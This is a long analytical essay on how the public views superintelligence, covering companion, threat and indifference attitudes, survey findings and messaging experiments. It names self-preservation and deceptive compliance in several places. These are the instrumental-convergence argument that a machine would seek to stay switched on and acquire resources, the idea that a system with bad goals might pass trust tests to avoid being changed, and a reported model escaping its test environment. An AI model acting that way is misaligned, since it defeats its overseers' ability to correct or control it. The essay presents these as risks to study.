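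The scores are also crude for individual answers. The software rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and "having a forever friend because they cant get up and leave" as cold. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable, but they still do not measure whether people expect AI to be safe. For example, one person compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. Human-likeness did not always go with trust either, since women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did but trusted AI less.

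### Whether attachment changes how dangerous AI seems

Considering a chatbot a friend is different from expecting to be friends with a superintelligence, so people who use AI for company do not necessarily hold the companion view, though they may seem the most likely to. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that YouGov conducted in May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had recently used a chatbot for at least one of several social or emotional purposes. A third of those users, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered the AI a friend.

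The best evidence on how such relationships affect people's beliefs comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 1,996 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a warmer or colder version of the same model, which they created by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had life experiences, while the cold versions were formal and distant.

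People who talked to the warm versions rated their chatbot 14 points closer to a friend on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, although the average was still nearer to tool. They also became more attached to it. When asked about AI assistants in general, they scored 11 points higher on whether such systems seem conscious and 5 points higher on whether they are conscious. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no clear change after a month in whether they believed such systems are conscious.

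Repeated warm conversation can therefore change what people believe about AI in general. The experiment varied the chatbot's manner rather than people's attachment, so it cannot show that attachment caused the change. The reported results also do not include how dangerous participants thought AI was, so someone could have finished the month more inclined to think AI is conscious but no less afraid of it.

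Other studies fit either possibility. *Digital Companionship* (2025), by Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, studied users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an AI companion app. Many users described real benefits, such as more confidence, but they remained cautious about AI's place in society, especially those who used ChatGPT. People who were already relaxed about AI may have been more likely to choose Replika. Some users are loyal to a single character, and that loyalty need not extend even to the product that runs it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 people in romantic relationships with AIs, quotes advice for anyone whose companion on Anthropic's chatbot Claude turns cold: tell him "You're not my Claude."

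The evidence so far shows that warm chatbots can create attachment and change some general beliefs about AI, but it is still unknown whether they also make people think superintelligence is less dangerous. Researchers could find out by asking participants about catastrophic risk before and after an experiment like this one.

### A friendly manner

The nurse wants to know whether a system cares about people, but a friendly manner is weak evidence that it does. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that it cares. A system that cares would be friendly 99% of the time, and one that doesn't would be friendly 95% of the time, because its makers trained it to please customers. After a friendly conversation, she should put the chance at 51%.

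Developers have reason to make all their systems friendly, since people like warm chatbots in short conversations. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a ten-point scale for how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year. When the researchers made their own model warmer, it also became more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score was 37% at the coldest setting tested and 89% at the warmest. Attachment can also form before people have judged whether a system is reliable, according to research reviewed in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*.

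A defender of the companion view can answer that people judge colleagues by conduct as well as manner, and trust those who admit mistakes, give unwelcome advice and stop when asked. A system that did these things when it had something to lose would give the nurse better grounds for trust, and Schwitzgebel's cautious AI should pass such tests. But a system with bad goals could pass them too, if it knew that failing would lead its makers to change it.

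### Experience with weaker systems

The nurse's good experiences are with today's chatbots, which depend on their owners for computing power and have never had the chance to take over the world. Until a system has another option, it may be impossible to tell whether it cooperates because it prefers to or because it has no better choice.

Experience can mislead even when the system stays the same. In the British experiment, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A month of warm conversation also didn't measurably improve their wellbeing.

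The threat view has a similar difficulty, since nobody has experience of a hostile superintelligence either. Experience would be a much better guide if AI improved gradually, because people could observe each slightly more powerful generation and stop if something went wrong. But this would require the slow progress that Bess hopes for and developers who are willing to stop.

### Bargaining power

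A partnership based on mutual benefit lasts as long as both sides need it. Weaker parties can sometimes protect themselves by being able to harm an attacker, and defenders of the mutual-advantage argument point out that small groups have often hurt much stronger ones. But this protection weakens as the gap in ability grows. If people had nothing to offer and no way to resist, they would depend on the AI's goodwill.

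Dependence is not always bad. A patient depends on a surgeon who knows far more than he does, but the surgeon doesn't rule him, because he can refuse the operation, find another surgeon or sue. People living with superintelligence would need similar options. Having several independent systems might provide them, as long as the systems didn't agree among themselves. The options could fade even without a conflict, as in Bruce's world, where the delegates may reject the robots' proposals but can rarely think of a reason to.

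### The owner behind the companion

The nurse imagines a relationship between herself and an AI, but the company that runs the AI is also part of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a companion's apparent concern can become "a channel of influence". It gives the example of an app whose users formed romantic attachments to a chatbot. In some cases, the chatbot was then used to sell them services or collect personal data. The influence could extend to politics. In an Elon University survey, 11% of companion users had used AI to help explore whom or what to vote for.

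The owner can also change the companion or take it away. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that her companion began refusing intimate conversation after a safety update. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 Reddit posts, quotes a user who felt "like a good friend had died" after losing a companion. Most posts (71%) mentioned no harm, though people who were happy with their companions may have been more likely to join the forum.

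Some developers choose not to exploit their users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions Flourish, an app that did not show the manipulative patterns researchers had found in other companions. A company's control over a companion can also protect people, because it allows the company to correct a dangerous one. But in a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. The stakes would be far higher with a superintelligence, which is why Bess insists on common ownership.

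### Decency and safety rules

Concern for AIs may be justified even if the electrician is right that they are dangerous. If a system can suffer, it is wrong to hurt it for no reason, just as it is wrong to mistreat a dangerous prisoner. If it can't, decent treatment may still be a good habit. Some users in *Digital Companionship* shared Kelly's worry that mistreating AIs leads to mistreating people.

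People who favour coexistence can also support strict rules. Bess thinks preventing an uncontrolled leap to superintelligence should be as high a priority as preventing nuclear war. In the American data, people who perceived more mind in AI were slightly less likely to support bans on sentient AI and on merging humans with machines (correlation −0.12). Support for those bans is an imperfect measure of support for safety, because someone might want to ban sentient AI to spare it from suffering.

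The two commitments can still conflict. If a companion turned out to be dangerous, its makers might have to change its character or shut it down, and people who thought it was conscious might see that as harming a friend. The British experiment suggests that a company could strengthen that belief within a month by making its chatbot warmer. The nurse can support both decent treatment and safety rules, but she should decide in advance what she would let engineers do if a companion she considered a friend became dangerous.

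## The threat view and what it neglects

The electrician expects people to suffer if a company builds a superintelligence. People who share that expectation hold it for at least three reasons, and a good answer to one reason may not answer the others.

### Enemy, uncaring machine or weapon

Some people expect AI to become an enemy. They think a machine with a mind of its own would want what a person would want in its position. It would know that its owners could switch it off, resent taking orders from slower thinkers, and revolt as soon as it could win. A defender of this view could add that chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of grudges and uprisings, so they might act hostile even if they feel nothing.

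Others fear that AI will not care about people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, defended this version of the threat view in its 2015 article *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which quotes two reasons from Stuart Russell. The first is that people find it very hard to specify everything they value, so the goal they give a machine may leave something out. The second is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a capable machine finish almost any job.

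Suppose a farm's AI has the goal of growing as much wheat as possible, and each unit of river water adds a tonne. The river holds 100 units and the goal doesn't include protecting fish, so the AI takes all 100. If the farmer adds a rule to leave 20 units for the fish, the AI takes 80, but it can still use up anything else he forgot to protect. People who fear uncaring AI expect a superintelligence to do the same with things everyone needs to live.

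A third group fears the people who would use AI as a weapon. A dictator today depends on soldiers who may refuse to shoot and informers who may not report what they see. With obedient machines he would need neither, and an obedient superintelligence might let one person rule the world. Just over half of Quinnipiac's respondents were most worried about misuse by humans.

The electrician is closest to the uncaring version, because his fear doesn't depend on whether the machine means any harm.

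### What an argument against malice leaves standing

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* prompted much of the public debate, and two prominent critics replied that machines could not be malicious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI would remain a tool for centuries because engineers could not make it human-like enough to have evil intentions. The philosopher John Searle argued that malice requires real motives, which require consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people are "not a real danger".

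MIRI replied that both men had responded to the plot of a Hollywood film rather than to Bostrom's scenario. In the film, AI becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent, until pride or anger drives it to rebel. In Bostrom's scenario, programmers make AI better at planning and science because those abilities are profitable. They may also have it improve its own design, which makes it more independent and harder to understand. It then harms people by carrying out the plans it ranks highest, which treat people as resources or competition. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anything that might stop it.

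Searle's conclusion depends on the false assumption that nothing can be dangerous without malice. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of unintended trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Invasive species can drive their competitors to extinction without malice. Searle's own example of a machine that is conscious of nothing was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. MIRI used the same example, since Deep Blue didn't need to be conscious to win. Even if Searle is right that machines will never be conscious, that does not weaken the argument that an uncaring superintelligence would be dangerous.

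An effective objection to Bostrom's argument would have to target a premise it needs. One is that engineers can build a system as good at planning in general as Deep Blue was at chess. Another is that a system with a badly specified goal would still work well enough to be dangerous. Knight Capital's losses show that simple software can efficiently produce the wrong result. A critic could answer that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant, but it might still have no reason to do what they meant.

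The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a better objection. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and asked why superhuman robots would want to take over. MIRI agreed that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's final goals, but pointed to instrumental convergence. This reply is strongest for goals without a limit, such as calculating pi. An AI that only had to keep one house warm would have much less use for the rest of the planet's resources.

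### Dread and unfamiliarity

People's fears do not depend only on arguments like these. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new or how controllable they were. They used factor analysis to reduce more than 50,000 ratings to a few factors. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises this research.

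The most important factor was dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other main factor was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, although experts who looked at expected deaths thought it much safer than the public did.

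Superintelligence seems to have all of these characteristics, so Slovic's account suggests that people would fear it more than the probability of harm alone would justify. The fear could still be reasonable, because the possibility of something killing everyone is a good reason to worry about it, though its newness is a weaker one.

### What worried Americans in 2025

In a survey about problems with AI, people worried less about superintelligence than about most of the other problems listed. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes the survey, which the research group Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The researchers recruited 403 people in the United States online and asked them to rate 16 possible concerns, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

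Superintelligence ranked 13th among the concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three, followed by job losses. Only low-quality AI content, relationships with AIs and the suffering of AIs ranked lower. But the average rating for superintelligence was above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and many of the middle ranks were so close that another sample could have produced a different order.

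Concerns that fit the weapon version ranked highest in this list. People or governments using AI against others is a large part of all three top concerns, and concentration of power and autonomous weapons ranked fifth and sixth. The gradual handover of decisions to AI ranked seventh. No item described a hostile machine, so the study does not measure how many people hold the enemy version. The longer description of the superintelligence item covered both a person who uses a superintelligence to control the world and a superintelligence that nobody can control.

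About half of the participants, chosen at random, read these longer descriptions as well as one-sentence definitions. Their average concern across all 16 items was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of this size cannot rule out a small effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the dangers would make people much more alarmed.

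People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the rest, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Someone's rating of superintelligence may therefore reflect general unease with AI as much as a view of superintelligence itself.

### British fears before ChatGPT

Many Britons were worried about AI well before chatbots were widely used. In a British Science Association survey, 36% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016).

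*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The survey presented eight common narratives about AI, four hopes and four matching fears. For example, the hope of using AI for military dominance is matched with the fear of an uprising in which that power turns on its owners. The table shows two hopes and two fears.

| Narrative | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
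|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |

Even the hopes of stronger defences and a perfect friend caused more concern than excitement. The researchers labelled one statement "Uprising", but the wording that people rated contained no reference to revolt or hostility. The 45% who were concerned may have been thinking of an enemy, an uncaring machine or just a loss of status.

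When asked to describe AI to a friend, though, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues feared that the robot image would draw attention to "gun-toting killer robots" and away from problems such as biased algorithms.

Sartori and Bocca, at the University of Bologna, later studied the same narratives. The British percentages may not hold elsewhere, since Cave and colleagues note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Early surveys often covered Western, English-speaking countries, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020).

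### Worldviews and fear

Slovic's factors help explain why people fear some hazards more than others. Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed, is an attempt to explain why different people fear different hazards. According to *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the theory's central claim is that people's perceptions of risk "reflect and reinforce" their commitment to a way of life.

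The theory has two dimensions. "Group" is how far people see themselves as part of a collective, and "grid" is how little freedom they have to make their own choices. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, describe the four worldviews that result:

- Hierarchists (high group, high grid) value order and trust institutions and experts.
- Egalitarians (high group, low grid) value equality and fairness.
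- Individualists (low group, low grid) value freedom of choice.
- Fatalists (low group, high grid) think that forces beyond human control decide what happens.

An egalitarian might therefore fear that AI will make a few people too powerful, while an individualist might be more afraid of a government that uses the danger as an excuse to control everyone.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested part of this idea on 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-scepticism all helped predict attitudes to AI. But they measured techno-scepticism with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone who agrees with that is almost bound to be wary of AI, so the techno-scepticism finding explains little.

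Broader values predict much less. Flanders and Nungsari's value profiles accounted for only about 0.7% of the variation in how people judged AI. Sorting people into profiles discards information, so the real influence of values may be larger. The theory's usual survey questions also work less well in some places. Borozdina and colleagues found that these questions predicted political and environmental views better in Arkansas than in Seoul, where answers to the questions meant to measure hierarchism were not consistent with one another.

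### Benefits forgone

Cave and colleagues warn that exaggerated fears could stop people from adopting useful systems, such as better medical diagnosis. People who see AI as dangerous may also underestimate what they would be giving up. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) both describe how, across many technologies, people tend to rate the ones they consider risky as less beneficial. But a dangerous technology can also be extremely useful, and someone whose general dislike of AI lowers their estimate of its benefits has not really weighed those benefits against the risks.

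The electrician could make the comparison explicit. Suppose that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through new medicines, and that a ban would delay it by ten years. The delay would lead to 50 million deaths that the medicines would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants a ban to save lives needs an estimate like this.

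### Harms without a culprit

The enemy and weapon versions both involve a villain, so they neglect harms that nobody intends. Travis M. describes how advertising agencies now let software decide which advertisements to run, and how video sites let it decide what people watch next. Each decision to hand over such a choice may be sensible and save money. If enough organisations do the same, people could lose most of their say over the future, even though no machine wanted power and nobody planned the loss.

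Someone watching for a revolt could miss this, because it wouldn't happen on any particular day. People who fear uncaring AI are better prepared, since they don't expect a villain. But those who picture a single system with a badly chosen goal may look for a machine to switch off, and switching one off would do little about thousands of separate decisions to rely on AI.

### A danger and its remedy

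A danger can be real even if a proposed remedy is unpopular or would not work, but people often judge the two together. The Cultural Cognition Project studies how values influence beliefs about risk. It found that people with individualistic and hierarchical worldviews became less willing to accept that global warming was happening or was dangerous when they heard that the solution was stricter pollution controls.

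The electrician could make the opposite mistake and assume that, because the danger is serious, a ban would reduce it. He also needs to know who would detect a secret project and what other governments would do about a country that refused to comply. A remedy for one version of the threat may make another worse. If a powerful government enforced a ban but exempted its own laboratories, fewer projects could go wrong, but that government might end up with the weapon other people fear.

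Public preferences show a similar gap between aims and methods. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw more risk in AI much more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Perceived risk made less difference to what form of regulation they wanted, or whether they wanted it to be national or international.

### Predictions with dates

How bad superintelligence would be and how soon it will arrive are separate questions. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and forecasters strongly tended to expect success in 15 to 25 years. Bostrom suggested that two decades is near enough to attract attention, far enough away to allow for unknown breakthroughs, and perhaps about as long as a forecaster's remaining career.

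Brooks concluded that people should relax. Kaj Sotala, one of the study's two authors, objected that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can be confident that it is far away.

People who hold the threat view can make the same error in reverse. If the electrician tells his neighbours that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and they are all alive in 2031, they will probably stop listening to him, even if his other reasons for concern are as good as before. Forecasts stated as probabilities are less memorable but fairer. In a 2013 survey of highly cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024. That did not happen, and a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance that it would not.

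Bostrom thought the researchers should have given more weight to late dates, but he still wanted work on safety to begin early. MIRI explains that developing safe AGI may take longer than developing AGI. Learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away.

### Fatalism

A person who thinks disaster is certain has no reason to try to prevent it. Few people are that certain, but many feel powerless. In the British survey, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old or lacked the expertise, some said nobody would ask them, and some thought nothing could stop the technology. One wrote, "Advances in technology will continuously happen regardless if it's negative or positive."

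Most individuals probably have very little influence over AI, but governments and large companies have much more. One respondent pointed out that consumers also have some influence as a group through the products they buy. Fatalists make a mistake when they take one person's lack of influence as proof that nobody could change the outcome.

It is unclear whether fear makes people fatalistic. Cave and colleagues found that feeling powerless was unrelated to which narratives people had heard of, so people who knew the story of an uprising were no more likely to feel resigned. But someone can know the story without fearing it. Resignation may also reduce fear. According to Borozdina and colleagues, fatalists tend to perceive less environmental risk than other people, partly because they are relatively disengaged.

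Some evidence also suggests that worried people have not given up, since support for safety-oriented rules is strongest among those who see more risk in AI. However, telling a pollster this takes little effort, and messages about extinction did worst when campaigners tested what would mobilise people, perhaps partly because the threat feels distant. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. None of these studies frightened a randomly chosen group and then recorded what its members did, which would be a much better test.

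### Vivid images and small probabilities

A defender of the threat view can reply that people often reach sound conclusions from inaccurate beliefs. A child who stays off a frozen pond because she thinks a monster lives under the ice is safer than one who has learned only that monsters don't exist. The same could be true of someone whose idea of superintelligence comes from *The Terminator*.

The picture still matters when people decide what to do. The child may walk onto the ice once someone convinces her that there is no monster. Engineers who took the film literally might test an AI for anger or consciousness, find neither, and approve a machine with a disastrous goal.

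Another reply is that strong precautions can make sense even if extinction is unlikely. MIRI argues that, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a system that is too safe would be much better than one that is not safe enough. The librarian put the chance of extinction at 10%. If a ten-year delay reduced that to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average, compared with the 50 million lost in the earlier example. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

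The calculation supports a ban only if the delay reduces the risk. If a ban drove research into secret military laboratories and raised the chance of extinction to 11%, the delay would cause 130 million additional deaths on average, 50 million from late medicines and 80 million from the added risk. The case for a ban therefore depends on how governments and companies would respond to it and on how dangerous superintelligence is.

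## The indifference view and what it neglects

The shopkeeper has rent to worry about, so he would probably skip the argument about a ban. A poll would record that he isn't worried about superintelligence, but rarely why. His reason determines what he may have overlooked and whether anything would change his mind.

### Five reasons for not worrying

Unconcern can come from inattention, disbelief, resignation or a considered judgement that the risk is small. Some people also accept the argument but find the idea too abstract to worry about. The "indifferent" class in *Whose AI?* could have included all these kinds of people. A survey could tell them apart with a few more questions.

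| Source of unconcern | What to ask | Answer that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not having heard | What have you heard about superintelligence? | Nothing, or a guess |
| Not believing | How likely is AI to far exceed human intelligence within 50 years? | Very unlikely |
| Too abstract to feel | How likely is a disaster, how bad would it be, and how often do you worry about it? | Likely enough to matter, terrible, and almost never |
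| Feeling powerless | Could people like you affect what happens? | No, so there is no point thinking about it |
| Judging the risk small | What is the best argument that superintelligence is dangerous, and why doesn't it persuade you? | An accurate summary and a reply |

Before explaining anything, the interviewer has to ask what people have heard, because the explanation would inform them. Some respondents will fit several rows. For example, someone who feels powerless has little reason to read about AI, so she may also be uninformed.

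Researchers can also present the argument for danger and see whose opinions change. People who had not heard it should change their opinions more than people who had already rejected it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe a pattern like this among 89 people at a Harvard talk. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence threatens human survival, and Kestin then raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

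But the newcomers had started with estimates about as high as everyone else's, and they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The result suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity had made any of them unconcerned.

The level of disbelief depends on the claim. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that Swedes were more sceptical about the more dramatic developments, and most ruled out AI that could do every job as well as humans. In a 2023 poll, only 15% of Americans called the broader idea that AI would become more intelligent than people "not at all likely".

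A former teacher in Lancashire, whom Diffusion calls Diane, expressed powerlessness when she said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." This remark doesn't show whether she is worried, so an interviewer would also have to ask how much the subject bothers her before counting her as indifferent.

### Little worry and broad support for rules

Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll is a useful baseline from before concern rose in 2026. The table gives its estimates for American adults.

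| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | Little or none 72%, a fair amount or more 28% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely | 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| Most likely cause of human extinction | Nuclear war 42%, pandemic 8%, AI 4% |
| Pause on some AI research | Support 51%, oppose 25%, neutral 20%, don't know 4% |
| Federal regulation like that of medicines | Yes 70%, no 21%, don't know 9% |
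| Overall effect of AI | More good 48%, more harm 31%, equal 19% |

If 72% worried little and 70% wanted regulation, at least 42% must have done both. Likewise, at least 23% worried little but supported a pause.

Salience explains much of this combination. A person has to think of AI unprompted to worry about it in daily life, but she can support regulation just by agreeing, when asked, that a powerful new product needs checking, as medicines do. Her answer can be sincere even if she doesn't think about AI again for months.

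The small share who chose AI as the likeliest cause of extinction leaves out anyone who took it seriously but ranked it second.

A slightly earlier YouGov poll had found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities suspected that "concerned" could mean thinking extinction was likely, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it, so it asked about everyday worry separately. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. This may be because job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, or because the question about overall harm covered every kind of complaint about AI.

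An unprompted question gives more direct evidence of salience. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

Support for rules could be shallow, since Rethink Priorities warned that some respondents may have made up an opinion on the spot, but later polls have found it too. In late 2025, 89% of 1,928 British adults agreed that AI products should wait until they "are proved to be safe", even if that slowed things down, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. People tend to agree with statements like that. AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, used a harder test in *The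 AI Safety Majority* (2026). It paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them, and American voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

### Why extinction may be hard to feel

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tries to explain why years of publicity about extinction have produced so little public pressure. It describes three psychological barriers.

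One explanation for indifference is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to what they already believe. The paper cites studies of people's reluctance to discuss dying, even in cancer care, and studies of advertising in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change.

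Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who extends the first year's increase in a straight line expects it to grow only elevenfold. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. Someone with this bias might think that AI which speeds up its own development is much further away than it is.

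The remaining barrier is a lack of personal connection. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect), but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper acknowledges that it borrows these explanations from other subjects and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Avoidance of death cannot explain why Britons named nuclear war so much more readily than AI, since both would kill them. Exponential growth bias may affect how soon people expect superintelligence, but 67% of Americans in 2023 still thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people.

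The lack of personal connection fits the comparison with nuclear war better. The paper notes that the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear weapons, and argues that this was possible because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

*Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* compares arguments about superintelligence to a dangerous gas with no smell. Gas suppliers add an odour so that people notice a leak, and the piece calls for an argument that does the same. One reply suggests that avoidance plays a part too, because the commenter was happy to keep "some intellectual distance" rather than become depressed.

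Experiments on other subjects suggest that a distant risk can be made to feel closer, but that this doesn't always change what people want done. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story about their own lives with help from an AI. In one experiment, the story was about cuts to science funding delaying the participant's medical appointment. In another, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Policy attitudes moved by only 0.16 for science funding but 0.54 for satellites.

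The writing mainly reduced the number of people who felt the subject had very little to do with them, a description that fits the shopkeeper well. However, in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), vivid letters about climate change increased empathy with people living in 2050 without detectably changing support for climate policy or donations. Nobody has yet shown which of these results would hold for superintelligence.

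*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends starting with harms that people already care about, such as lost jobs and chatbots that damage children's mental health. Public pressure over these harms could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which might later help prevent catastrophes. The paper compares this to how separate worries about air quality and wildlife grew into environmental policy.

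It also admits that the effort could go no further than something like an age limit for chatbots. Even a good audit of consumer products might miss a dangerous system that a company used only internally.

### Experiments with different warnings

The American message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method ranks the messages clearly, but a message can come last and still persuade people. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also greatly weaken a theme's result, as happened with mental health. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

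A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. The scale is probably relative, since the top theme scored exactly 100, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Jobs did best in the American test, which had no environmental theme, so the choice of themes affects which one looks strongest.

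One worry is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies benefit from flooding public debate with possible future risks, much as cigarette companies benefited from calling for more research. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by contrast, argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in interest and investment, and that companies' statements also show strong concern about immediate harms. It grants that very abstract warnings could distract if they explicitly played down current harms.

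In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in one style so that only their content would differ.

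Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one study, the rated severity of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in a larger study. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

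Reading five headlines once cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The experiments also measured individuals' opinions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that existential risk could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms even if the public stayed equally worried about both.

Campaigners may not have to choose between the two kinds of warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026. The most effective story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The firm says this order worked for conservative and liberal men and women, but focus groups are small and don't show how many people nationally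 would agree.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue in detail against treating AI as a potential superintelligence. The technologies they call "normal" include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They think optimists and pessimists both treat AI as a separate species, and they object to this. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. A new capability has little effect until organisations work out how to use it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it.

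The full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. It recommends that governments reduce the uncertainty and rely on resilience, the ability to limit damage, recover and adapt, to deal with catastrophic risks. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from backups is safer without having to predict whether an attacker will be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI that nobody controls.

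More drastic measures, designed for a superintelligence that people cannot control, could do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If a government allowed only three companies to develop advanced AI, everyone would depend on those three, and a flaw in one company's system could affect a third of the country at once.

A person who accepts this argument has considered the danger and wants governments to act on it, so she is not neglecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that, if they fail, could show her she is wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later clarification, adds that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks, and that they never meant to make adapting to AI sound trivial.

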